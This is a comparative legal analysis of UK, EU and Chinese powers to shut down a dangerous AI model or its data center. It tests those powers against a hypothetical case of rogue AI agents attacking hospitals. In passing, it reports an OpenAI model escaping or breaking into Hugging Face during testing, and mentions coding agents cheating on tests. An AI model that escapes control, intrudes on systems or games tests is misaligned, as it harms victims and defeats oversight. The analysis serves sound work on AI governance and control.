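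A minister must present emergency regulations to Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them. If Parliament is in recess and not due back within five days, it must return early. The two houses can also amend or cancel the regulations. Even with approval, the regulations expire after 30 days, though the minister can make new ones. A US national emergency expires after a year.

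A developer ordered to shut down a model could restart it as soon as the regulations lapsed. But under the Act, lapsing does not affect anything already done under the regulations, so officials who had confiscated a copy of the model's weights would not automatically have to return it.

Judges can also review the regulations and strike them down if they breach human rights law. The Act requires ministers to consider the importance of letting the courts hear such challenges.

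### Why ministers avoided the Act in the pandemic

Ministers did not use Part 2 during the COVID-19 pandemic, although the enormous threat to life made it the obvious occasion to do so. They imposed lockdowns in England under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, and Parliament passed a separate Coronavirus Act within a week. BASW's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, a guide for social workers, notes that the temporary changes to social care law did not rely on the 2004 Act either.

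In March 2020 Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that emergency regulations under the 2004 Act might not survive a court challenge, because the government had known about the problem early enough to legislate in the normal way. The 1984 Act was also more convenient, because urgent regulations under it could run for 28 days before Parliament had to approve them. Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, thought ministers should have used the 2004 Act because it gave Parliament more control.

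These reasons would carry less weight in the test case, because there is no AI equivalent of the 1984 Act and Parliament cannot pass a law between six o'clock and midnight. The developer might argue that ministers saw the danger coming and chose not to legislate, but the Act does not exclude foreseeable emergencies. The need for regulations must be urgent, and by that Friday evening it would be.

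### Suspending a communications provider

British ministers also have powers over communications companies that they can use without an emergency under the 2004 Act. The closest to a shutdown power is section 132 of the Communications Act 2003. It lets a Secretary of State require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a provider's right to operate. The minister must reasonably believe that this is necessary for national security, or to protect the public from a threat to safety or health. The suspension can be indefinite, and it can cover the whole business or just one network, service or facility. The provider can object afterwards.

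Section 132 is much more useful than section 706 of the US Communications Act because a British minister could use it on fiber-optic cables in peacetime, after a purely domestic loss of control.

It is less clear whether the power covers the servers inside a data center. A "network" means a system for conveying signals, so the lines and routers that connect a data center qualify. A "service" must provide internet access, carry calls or messages between people, or mainly convey signals. A chatbot mainly computes answers, so offering one almost certainly does not make its developer a provider.

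The government would do better to argue that the data center is an "associated facility", which the Act defines to include facilities that make it possible to deliver other services over a network. An AI data center fits that definition, but so does the server running any online shop, and a judge might doubt that Parliament meant to let ministers suspend all of those. A suspension limited to the developer's rented servers would be easier to defend than one covering the whole building.

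### Vendor directions and national security notices

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets ministers designate a vendor they consider a national security risk and restrict public communications providers' use of its equipment and services. In October 2022, the government designated the Chinese company Huawei and directed 35 telecom operators to remove its equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

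An AI developer could in principle become a designated vendor. Ministers could then direct phone companies to stop using its model to manage their networks. The developer could still serve everyone else, because the direction binds the phone companies, not the vendor. A cloud provider could receive a direction only if it also runs a public network or service, or provides facilities for one.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs surveillance, has a much wider definition. It treats a company as a telecommunications operator if it helps people create, manage or store communications sent over a network. That clearly covers cloud storage, and probably a chatbot that keeps its users' conversations. In early 2025, the government reportedly used a related power in the Act to demand access to encrypted backups in Apple's iCloud.

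Under section 252 of the Act, a Secretary of State can give an operator in the UK a "national security notice" requiring it to take specified steps. These can include "any conduct" for dealing with an emergency, so an order to stop a customer's model seems possible. However, the section's examples mostly concern helping the intelligence services, and a company could argue that Parliament meant the power to secure operators' assistance rather than to close them down.

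A national security notice would also be slower than a suspension. A judicial commissioner, normally a current or former senior judge, must approve the notice first, and the minister must consult the company. The company can then ask for a review, and generally does not have to carry out the disputed steps during the review. An American developer with no British business might not count as "in the United Kingdom". The compute operator would be easier to reach, and less likely to ask for a review if it was willing to help.

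### Data centers and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In September 2024, the government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, a category that already included energy and water. The designation gave data centers priority help from the National Cyber Security Centre and a team of officials to monitor threats to them. It did not impose legal duties on data centers or give ministers any power to close them.

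The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend Britain's cybersecurity regulations to data centers, companies that manage other firms' IT systems, and "critical suppliers" that regulators designate (Shelby, 2026, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). The existing regulations cover essential services such as energy, health and transport, along with some digital businesses, including cloud providers. As introduced, the bill covers data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own business, so it would easily include the largest AI sites.

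An AI developer would not be covered merely for training a model. It might count as a cloud provider if it sold access to the model over the internet, because the existing regulations define cloud computing as access to a flexible pool of shared computing resources. The developer would argue that it sells the model's answers rather than computing power. A regulator could avoid that argument by designating the developer as a critical supplier, but designation would take more than a few hours.

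The bill would also let the Secretary of State give regulated companies directions to protect national security. The law firm Gowling WLG's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes these as specific, proportionate steps during major cyber incidents, and gives "temporary network isolation" as an example. Isolating the developer's rented servers would cut the agents off from their targets but leave the servers running. It is less certain that the Secretary of State could order them switched off.

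Under the bill as introduced, a company that disobeyed a direction could face a penalty of £17 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. That would deter a large cloud provider far more than the small fine under section 706.

The government has been widening this part of the bill. In August 2026, the minister Baroness Lloyd tabled amendments, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). One amendment would describe the minister's powers as applying "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the government was also considering a ban on buying from risky suppliers.

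Incident reporting may prove as useful as the directions. Regulated companies would have to notify officials within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains. They would have to report some incidents even if those incidents had not yet disrupted service. Both deadlines are far shorter than the one in the American House bill.

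None of this is law yet. The House of Commons passed the bill on June 16, 2026, and it went to the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, the next day (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). In October, the Lords defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of the legislation and for a register of hostile foreign powers (Martin 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24. The bill returns to the Lords this Monday, December 7, and both houses must agree on the text before it becomes law.

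### The proposed last-resort power

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to add an explicit shutdown power to the bill before it left the Commons. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) proposed that regulations could let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data center or an AI system it runs. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, had signed the amendment by early June.

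The trigger was narrower than the one in the American House bill, and would not cover a coding agent that cheated on a test. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of relevant computer systems, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk". This term meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, severe and large-scale harm to human life, or significant damage to national security.

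Sobel's amendment also dealt with practical problems that the House bill leaves open. It applied to data-center operators, so a shutdown would not have depended on a developer's cooperation. Operators would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, practice receiving an order, and keep a secure channel to the minister, which would help staff tell a real order from a forgery. If an operator disobeyed or seemed about to, officials could have closed the premises or turned off the systems themselves. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could have canceled the measures taken against an operator or awarded compensation.

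The wording still had gaps. It covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services, so it might not have covered an unreleased model that escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did in July. The amendment did not set an expiry date for a shutdown or require anyone to save the model's weights. Ministers would also have had to write regulations to create the power.

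The Commons passed the bill without Sobel's amendment, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, promoted a last-resort power in the Lords. By early September, peers were calling for a kill switch as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). One response was that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). In June, the Commons had rejected a clause requiring a national strategy on that subject by 255 votes to 77 (Valerie Vaz MP, 2026, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

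### Why the government said no

On September 11, the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government policy, said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). It argued mainly that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available or was developed elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) summarizes the BBC's report of the decision.

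Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had some sympathy with this. He thought a switch in one country would be largely ineffective unless AI providers and infrastructure companies cooperated, according to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

The government's argument is sound for a model running in Virginia, because blocking British users' access would not stop its agents from attacking British hospitals. But the argument is weak for a model running in a data center outside London. Turning off those servers would stop the attacks coming from them, even if another copy existed abroad, and might give hospitals time to repair their systems. Sobel's amendment was about data centers, so it addressed the case where a British order would do the most good.

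Kokotajlo's objection is partly an argument for preparation. Sobel's proposal would have made the operators of British data centers cooperate and rehearse, but it could not have made developers and data centers abroad do so. Britain would need agreements with other countries, especially the United States, to cover those.

In an emergency, ministers could still use the Civil Contingencies Act, which is far broader than the power they rejected, but they would have to improvise its use against an AI company. No operator would have practiced receiving the order, and lawyers would be drafting the regulations while the agents were operating.

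### The October amendment and foreign AI companies

Five weeks later, on October 19, the government proposed some new powers over AI companies after all, in an amendment to the cyber bill. The amendment is meant to help officials learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would set the details later through regulations, after consulting the industry.

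*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for companies that refuse. As described, the amendment would let the government investigate companies but not shut anything down. It could still help officials get logs or examine a model after an incident, which the British statutes on communications companies do not clearly allow.

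The amendment could apply to developers anywhere in the world. Smith explains that if a British energy company or data center used a foreign model, the model's developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier. The same could happen if the company built its own system on a model with publicly released weights. In that case, inspecting the developer might achieve little, because the developer would not control the British company's copy.

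Enforcement against a developer abroad would depend on what it had to lose in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, but a Chinese laboratory that only published its weights online could ignore a British inspector.

Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine the amendment because the government introduced it at the last main stage for changes. The complaint is fair, given how open-ended the power is. The promised consultation only partly addresses it, because the companies would be discussing regulations after Parliament had already agreed to the principle.

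Smith also worries about losing access to foreign models. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Those figures make the worry plausible, but the delays happened before this amendment existed. Developers would probably care more about how often British officials demanded tests, and whether officials accepted results from other countries, than about the fact that the power existed.

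### The test case in Britain

Suppose the American developer's model is running in a data center near London. Ministers would first need to know whom the agents are attacking. If the victims include British hospitals, banks or power companies, a Secretary of State could reasonably find an emergency under the 2004 Act and, acting alone, sign regulations that evening.

The regulations could require the compute operator to copy the logs and the weights, stop the developer's model and keep the copies for investigators. This would give the operator the valid written order it wants, so the model could be offline by midnight. The operator's other customers could keep their service. The minister would then have to present the regulations to Parliament, probably on Monday, and win a vote in both houses within the following week. The developer could ask the High Court to suspend the regulations before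 the vote.

Writing the regulations would probably be the slowest step. Officials could prepare a draft in advance, but the minister would still have to be satisfied that each measure was proportionate to the emergency at hand. A rushed order to close the whole data center would be much easier to challenge than one that named the developer's servers.

If the agents had broken into only a few software companies, the regulations would be hard to justify. A minister could still use section 132 to have Ofcom suspend the network connections to the rented servers on grounds of public safety or national security. The model would keep running, but its agents could no longer reach their targets through those connections. A victim could also ask the High Court for an emergency injunction, which a duty judge can grant at night. To get the logs and weights, the police would have to go to a judge and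 link the material to a suspected crime. Like American prosecutors, they would have difficulty showing that anyone intended the break-ins.

If the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill were in force, ministers could direct the compute operator to isolate the servers without determining that there was an emergency under the 2004 Act. They would still have to show a risk to national security, and a few break-ins at software companies might not be enough.

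None of these orders would stop the developer from restarting the model from its own copy if that copy is stored in the United States. Emergency regulations apply only in the parts of the UK that they name. British officials would have to ask the US government to deal with that copy, and the developer could be serving it from an American data center before US officials had decided which statute to use.

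## European Union: powers over AI models, cloud services and data centers

In the European Union, several authorities share the powers to stop an AI model and seize its weights, whereas a British minister could do both with one document. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can take a model off the European market, and national cybersecurity agencies can instruct cloud providers and data-center operators. Emergency and police powers belong to the 27 member states.

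### Taking a model off the market

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said this made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". The Act's strongest power over these models is in the Commission's *Article 93*, which lets the Commission request that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

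The article's term is "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue under *Article 101*, the same fine as for refusing an evaluation.

The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if it has evaluated the model under Article 92 and has a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. For a withdrawal, Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A developer could object that the most drastic measure should not be the easiest to justify. The wording favors the Commission, but a court would still ask whether a milder measure would have been enough.

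Developers have a right to be heard before the Commission acts. *Article 94*, in Mishcon de Reya's edition of the Act, gives them the procedural rights in the EU's regulation on product inspections. That regulation, published on EUR-Lex (2024), gives a company at least 10 working days to respond to a planned measure. Officials can act first if the matter is too urgent to wait, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

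A non-urgent withdrawal would therefore take at least two weeks, and probably months if the Commission evaluated the model first. A fine would take longer, because the Commission would have to send the developer its preliminary findings and wait at least 21 days for an answer.

### The Commission's new interim orders

In July 2026, the European Commission adopted procedural rules that give it something much closer to an emergency power. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case against the developer. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find "prima facie" (at first sight) that the developer has broken the Act. The rules took effect on August 10.

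The Commission probably could not create this power by itself. The regulation cites two provisions of the AI Act as its legal basis. One lets the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluating models, and the other lets it set arrangements and safeguards for cases that may end in a fine. Neither clearly covers taking a model off the market before a case begins. When EU legislators wanted the Commission to have interim powers over online platforms, they wrote them into the Digital Services Act itself.

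The regulation does not cite Article 93 as a basis, though the Commission could reasonably argue that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the new rules only explain how it would do so urgently. The clause was already in the draft that the Commission released for comment in March, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

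A developer could take this dispute to the EU's courts, which can review every Commission decision under the Act, as *Recital 169* confirms in Mishcon de Reya's edition. A legal challenge does not automatically suspend a decision, so the developer would have to ask the court's president for a suspension and would be bound by the interim order in the meantime.

Another weakness is that these powers require an infringement. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). If a developer could not stop its agents from breaking into other companies' computers, the Commission could easily find an apparent breach of that duty. A breach would be harder to find if the developer had taken every sensible precaution, although the danger would be the same.

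An order restricting a model's availability on the EU market may also leave the servers running. Under the AI Act, making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business. A developer could block its European customers and keep serving customers in America and Asia from a data center in Europe. The rule depends on where the developer offers its model, not on its users' citizenship, so the developer could block users by location. That would be easier than sorting them by nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June.

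The Commission also has to learn about an emergency before it can act. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU found out about OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The evaluation unit of the Commission's AI Office had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Those requests asked how developers were complying with the Act, a much milder step than ordering a developer to withdraw a model within hours.

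### Stopping an AI system that presents a risk

The AI Act treats models separately from AI systems, which are products built on models, such as chatbots or agents. *Article 79* of the Act gives national product-safety authorities power over systems that endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

An authority first evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not, the authority can provisionally ban the system from its national market. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object. Under *Article 81*, the Commission has up to six months from the original notification to settle a dispute.

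Fifteen working days is a maximum, so an authority could in theory give the company an hour. The evaluation is harder, because the Act's detailed safety requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and legislators have postponed most of them until December 2027. An ordinary coding agent that attacked other computers might be dangerous without breaking any rule that a national authority can enforce today. By March 2026, only eight countries had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point, although the deadline was the previous August.

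Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved much of this work to the EU's AI Office in Brussels. According to the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, including the leading companies' own chatbots and agents. National authorities still supervise most systems that one company builds on another's model, like the rogue agent in the Brown University example.

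The amendments gave the AI Office stronger tools for these systems than the Commission has for models. It can inspect a company's premises and order it to retain data. It can also use the corrective measures in the product-inspection regulation, including "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable", which is the closest EU product law comes to describing a shutdown. A company that disobeys can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily revenue for each day of delay. For a company earning €36.5 billion a year, that is €5 million a day, a quarter of the maximum in the American AI Kill Switch Act.

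If nothing else will remove a serious risk, the AI Office can also ask for a warning or the removal of content on the product's website or app. If the company ignores the request, the office can require other online service providers to restrict access. This could keep new users away from a dangerous agent, but it would not stop one already running.

The office must notify the authorities of the affected countries before it restricts a system, but it does not need their consent. It can skip the usual hearing in urgent cases. As with models, however, its job is to enforce the Act, so it would have to identify a rule the company had broken.

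### Instructions to cloud providers and data centers

The NIS2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, lists cloud and data-center providers under sectors of "high criticality". Each country must let its cybersecurity authority issue binding instructions to the most important companies in these sectors, which generally include the large ones. These instructions can cover "measures necessary to prevent or remedy an incident". The authority must normally give the company its preliminary findings and time to respond, but it can skip this if waiting would prevent immediate action.

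It is unclear whether NIS2 lets an authority instruct a cloud provider to shut down a customer's servers. If AI agents on rented servers attack a hospital, the hospital has an incident, but the cloud provider's service is working normally. The directive does not specify whose incident an instruction must address. An authority could reasonably argue that stopping the servers is necessary to end the attack. A developer would reply that NIS2 exists to make companies secure their own networks, not to police their customers. The authority's argument would be stronger if the agents had also tampered with the provider's systems.

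NIS2 also has a power of suspension, but it is slow. If instructions fail, the authority must set a deadline, and only after the company misses it can officials suspend, or ask a court to suspend, a "certification or authorisation" for its services. A company that needs no licence to rent out servers may have nothing to suspend. Officials can also seek to temporarily ban the company's chief executive from running it. Both measures end once the company complies. *Recital NIS2 133*, in Hannes Snellman's edition, stresses how severely such measures can affect the company and its users.

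Because NIS2 is a directive, it does not bind companies until a country puts it into national law. Germany's version, in force since December 2025, lets the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) order a major cloud provider to take the measures needed to prevent or fix a security incident. If the provider misses a deadline, the BSI can ask the authority that licensed it to suspend the licence until the provider complies.

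Suppose the BSI told a data-center operator in Frankfurt on a Friday evening to disconnect one customer within two hours. In Germany, a formal objection normally suspends an official order, but the BSI could require immediate compliance for urgent public reasons. The operator would then have to persuade a court to restore the suspension. An operator that only wanted a valid written order would probably obey.

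NIS2 sets a minimum, so countries can go further. Since 2021, German law has let the BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency, order large telecom companies to redirect traffic to an address the agency chooses if this is needed to avert a serious danger. That could cut AI agents off from their targets without anyone entering the data center.

### The EU's crisis laws

The EU has adopted several crisis laws and plans, but none lets it order the shutdown of a particular model or data center.

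| Instrument | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Solidarity Act (2025) | Supports detection of attacks and supplies emergency responders | A country asks for help |
| Cyber crisis blueprint (2025) | Sets out how governments and EU bodies should share information and coordinate | Each government; the plan is not binding |
| Digital Services Act, Article 36 | Makes very large platforms and search engines reduce their part in a crisis | The Commission, after national regulators recommend it |
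| Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (2024) | Keeps goods, services and workers moving | The Council, which represents national governments, declares the emergency |

Article 36 is the only one of these that lets the Commission compel an online service to change what it does in a crisis. It applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health across much of the EU. The Commission can then require a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly European users to assess whether it is contributing to the threat and take effective measures to limit any contribution. The company chooses the measures, so an AI company could block suspicious accounts even if officials wanted the whole model offline. The article covers only services that the Commission has already designated as very large, and many AI agents are neither platforms nor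 search engines.

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act is limited in the same way as the American Defense Production Act because it is meant to maintain supplies. The Commission can ask companies to prioritize orders for scarce goods, but they can decline. The Cyber Solidarity Act would help the victims more, because its reserve of private security companies could help a country's hospitals remove intruders while officials looked for a way to stop the agents.

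### Why the strongest powers are national

Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the "sole responsibility" of each member state, so the AI Act does not affect national-security powers. NIS2 does not require countries to share information if doing so would harm their essential security interests (text published by Osborne Clarke, 2025). A government could therefore withhold intelligence about an AI attack even from a neighboring country whose data center was the source.

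EU law limits what national governments can do, though. The AI Act is meant to set uniform rules for AI products, so a country generally cannot add its own restrictions just because it thinks a model is unsafe. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. An order to stop a particular attack would be much easier to defend than a national ban on a type of model.

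Among member states, France has a 1955 law that lets the government declare a state of emergency by decree if serious breaches of public order create an imminent danger, or if an event amounts to a public calamity. Parliament must approve any extension beyond 12 days. AI agents that disabled hospitals across the country could meet this test, but a few break-ins at software companies would not.

The powers in the 1955 law mostly suit riots and terrorism. They include curfews, house searches and closing meeting places. The interior minister can also cut off an online service, but only one that incites or glorifies terrorism, so officials would need other powers to stop an AI model.

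French authorities would probably use an ordinary police power that needs no state of emergency. Each French department has a prefect, who represents the state. If the prefect's normal means can't deal with an urgent threat to public safety, the prefect can requisition any property or service and order "any useful measure" until the threat ends. In October 2022, prefects used this power to order some fuel-depot workers who were on strike back to work. Those orders were meant to maintain a supply, but the wording is broad enough to allow an order to stop servers. Anyone who deliberately disobeys risks six months in prison and a €10,000 fine.

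French Prime Minister Gabriel Attal ordered a block on TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, during deadly riots there in May 2024. Civil-liberties groups asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, to suspend the block. The court refused on May 23, and the government lifted the block six days later.

The court ruled the block unlawful in April 2025, but it accepted that a prime minister can cut off a service in exceptional circumstances, even without a statute authorizing it. The events must be particularly serious, with no milder technical measure immediately available. The block can last only as long as officials need to find and introduce a milder measure. Attal broke the last condition by ordering a complete block without that time limit.

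A carefully written AI shutdown order could meet these conditions. A prime minister could stop a model for a few days while engineers worked out how to block only the dangerous agents. The case also shows that later review gives a company little protection, since the ruling came more than ten months after the block had ended.

### The test case in Ireland

Suppose the American developer serves its European customers from rented servers in a data center near Dublin. At 6 p.m. on Friday, officials in Brussels and Dublin want the model stopped by midnight.

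The Commission could try an interim order. It has grounds for urgency, and the developer's admission that it needs to fix a fault would help to show an apparent breach of the AI Act. But the Commission normally makes decisions as a body of 27 commissioners, so the order would be quick only if they had already authorized one of them to sign it. Under the Commission's procedural rules, any time limit starts on the next working day, so a six-hour deadline set on Friday would not start until Monday. Officials would therefore need to write an order that took effect immediately.

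The developer refuses, and the Commission could respond only with a fine months later. It could not send the order to the compute operator instead. One advantage over the British regulations is that the order would also forbid the developer from serving European customers from its stored copy in the United States. But it would not stop agents working for the developer itself or for customers outside Europe.

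Under NIS2, officials could directly instruct the compute operator, which is willing to obey. Irish officials would need an Irish law to do this, and Ireland missed the October 2024 deadline for passing it. Even with that law in force, they might lack jurisdiction, because NIS2 puts a cloud provider under the authority of the country where it has its main European establishment. For Amazon's cloud business that country is Luxembourg, so Irish officials would have to wait for a request from Luxembourg before acting against servers in Ireland.

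Ireland also lacks a convenient emergency law. Its constitution allows sweeping emergency legislation only in time of war or armed rebellion. Officials would do better to ask the High Court for an injunction against the developer, the compute operator and the building's owner, which a judge can grant at night. As in the United States, a hacked company would find it easier to bring a legal claim than officials would, and the case could continue into Saturday.

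If most of the victims were French hospitals, France would have the strongest reason to act but no power over the servers, because a French prefect could not issue orders in Dublin. French officials could have carriers block traffic from the data center, though the agents might find another route. They could also ask the authority responsible for the compute operator to act under NIS2. That authority could refuse only on limited grounds, such as its country's national security, but the directive sets no deadline for its answer.

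To preserve evidence, the AI Office could order the developer to retain its logs if the agents were the developer's own product. The Commission's July rules also allow it to access the model weights and the servers that host them during an evaluation. To collect copies from the compute operator that night, Irish police would need a judge's warrant and would have to show reasonable grounds to suspect a crime.

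## China: powers to suspend AI services and restrict networks

Chinese officials don't need a judge's approval to order a developer or its cloud provider to stop operating, or to cut off a whole region's networks. Cutting off networks is the most drastic option, but in an AI emergency officials would probably prefer their ordinary powers over companies, which are more precise. None of these powers would do much to stop people abroad from using Chinese models they have already downloaded.

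### Cutting off a region

Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law allows the State Council, China's cabinet, to order or approve "temporary measures such as restrictions on network communications" in specified regions. The measures must be necessary to safeguard national security and public order, or to deal with a major "societal security incident". The law took effect in 2017, and this provision was Article 58 until amendments renumbered it on January 1, 2026. The quotations come from *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

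The translator added the "or". The Chinese text has only a comma there, so the article may require both conditions. This would matter for AI because China's national emergency plan classes cybersecurity incidents as accidents, not as societal security incidents such as crime, terrorism and unrest. On the stricter reading, officials would have to treat the agents' break-ins as a crime or wait until the break-ins caused wider disorder. In practice, the State Council would decide for itself what the article means.

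The article does not specify how long "temporary" is, or require officials to publish the order or hear anyone affected by it. A shutdown in Xinjiang before the law existed is the best guide to how large a restriction could be. After deadly riots in Urumqi on July 5, 2009, the government cut off internet access across Xinjiang, a region of more than 20 million people that covers about a sixth of the country. It also blocked text messages and international calls. Officials reopened a few state news sites in late December but did not fully restore access until May 14, 2010, ten months after the riots. Some local websites still worked inside the region, and business owners took trains to neighboring Gansu to read their email.

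A similar order could stop AI agents in one region from attacking computers elsewhere. But like section 706 in the United States, it would leave the model running. It would also cut off every hospital and bank in the region and make it harder for investigators to reach the servers remotely. Officials who could identify the data center would have little reason to use such an order.

### Orders to one company

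The Cybersecurity Law's rules on security incidents provide a much better legal basis for a shutdown. Under Article 57, when an incident occurs, officials must require network operators to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to remove the danger and keep the harm from spreading. Turning off a model would clearly be such a measure.

These rules also avoid the disputes over definitions that weaken the American and British communications laws. The law defines a network as a system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information, which clearly includes servers doing inference. A "network operator" can be a network's owner, its manager or a company that provides services on it, so officials could address the order to both the developer and the compute operator. A landlord that supplies only a building and electricity might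 fall outside the definition.

Under Article 58, provincial or national officials can also summon the head of a company whose network has a fairly serious security risk, and the company must then make the changes they require. A Chinese executive would understand this meeting, often called an "interview", as an order.

The compute operator has another reason to cooperate. Article 29 prohibits anyone from giving technical support to people they know are attacking networks. If the operator kept renting out the servers after officials had shown it evidence of the break-ins, it could be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000), and its responsible staff could be detained for up to 15 days. The operator might reply that no person was carrying out the attacks, but few companies would want to rely on that argument with the police.

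Fines for developers are fairly small. A company that neglects its basic security duties, including the duty to respond to incidents, can usually be fined no more than 500,000 yuan. The maximum is 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), which applies when the consequences are exceptionally severe, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. By comparison, the American AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of $20 million a day. A Chinese developer would worry more about its licences, its executives and its future relations with the government than about the fines.

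The amendments added an article on AI, Article 20, which promises state support for research as well as stronger risk monitoring and "security supervision". It does not authorize shutdowns.

### Registration and suspension of AI services

China regulates AI services mainly through the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023; English translation in AGORA), which seven government bodies issued. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment, and its provider must file its details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, developers do this before they release a chatbot to the public.

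By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed this filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had also registered 955 apps and features that run on another provider's filed model. Each of these apps and features must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. In an emergency, officials could use this register to find out which public services depend on a dangerous model, and warn a hospital's supplier before turning the model off.

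If a provider breaks the 2023 rules and no other law sets the penalty, officials can order it to correct the fault by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or if "the circumstances are serious". The rules do not define "serious" or limit how long a suspension can last.

But the rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they exempt models still in testing and agents that companies use internally. OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face came from a test, so the rules would not have covered a similar incident in China. Officials would have to use the Cybersecurity Law, which has no such exemption.

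App stores give the government another way to restrict a service. Huawei's store now checks whether AI apps have completed their filing, according to the state news site China.com.cn. It reports that in the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026, officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents and took down nine open-source datasets. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that officials had dealt with another 2,400 websites and apps in the second phase by September. The figures do not separate closures from milder measures. The campaign's targets included unregistered models, false information and sexual content, so it is evidence of how often Chinese regulators intervene, but not of how they would handle a loss of control.

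The Cyberspace Administration of China is also drafting broader rules on internet services. The July version, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), would require every online service to get approval from the telecommunications authorities and forbid internet access providers from serving any that lack it. If officials could withdraw a developer's approval quickly, its access provider would have to cut the developer off.

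### How long suspensions have lasted

Some suspensions have been short and narrow. In 2024, a district office of the regulator in Chongqing found that a website called Kaishanhou AI Writing Master had generated prohibited content. The office ordered the company to suspend the site's AI writing function for 15 days.

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, was barred from registering new users for much longer, more than 18 months. The CAC imposed the ban on July 2, 2021, while officials investigated the company's handling of data, and two days later it told app stores to remove the app. Didi could not register new users again until January 16, 2023, but people who already had the app could still book rides throughout. Removing an AI app from stores would likewise leave the model running for existing users, so it would do little to stop agents that were already attacking.

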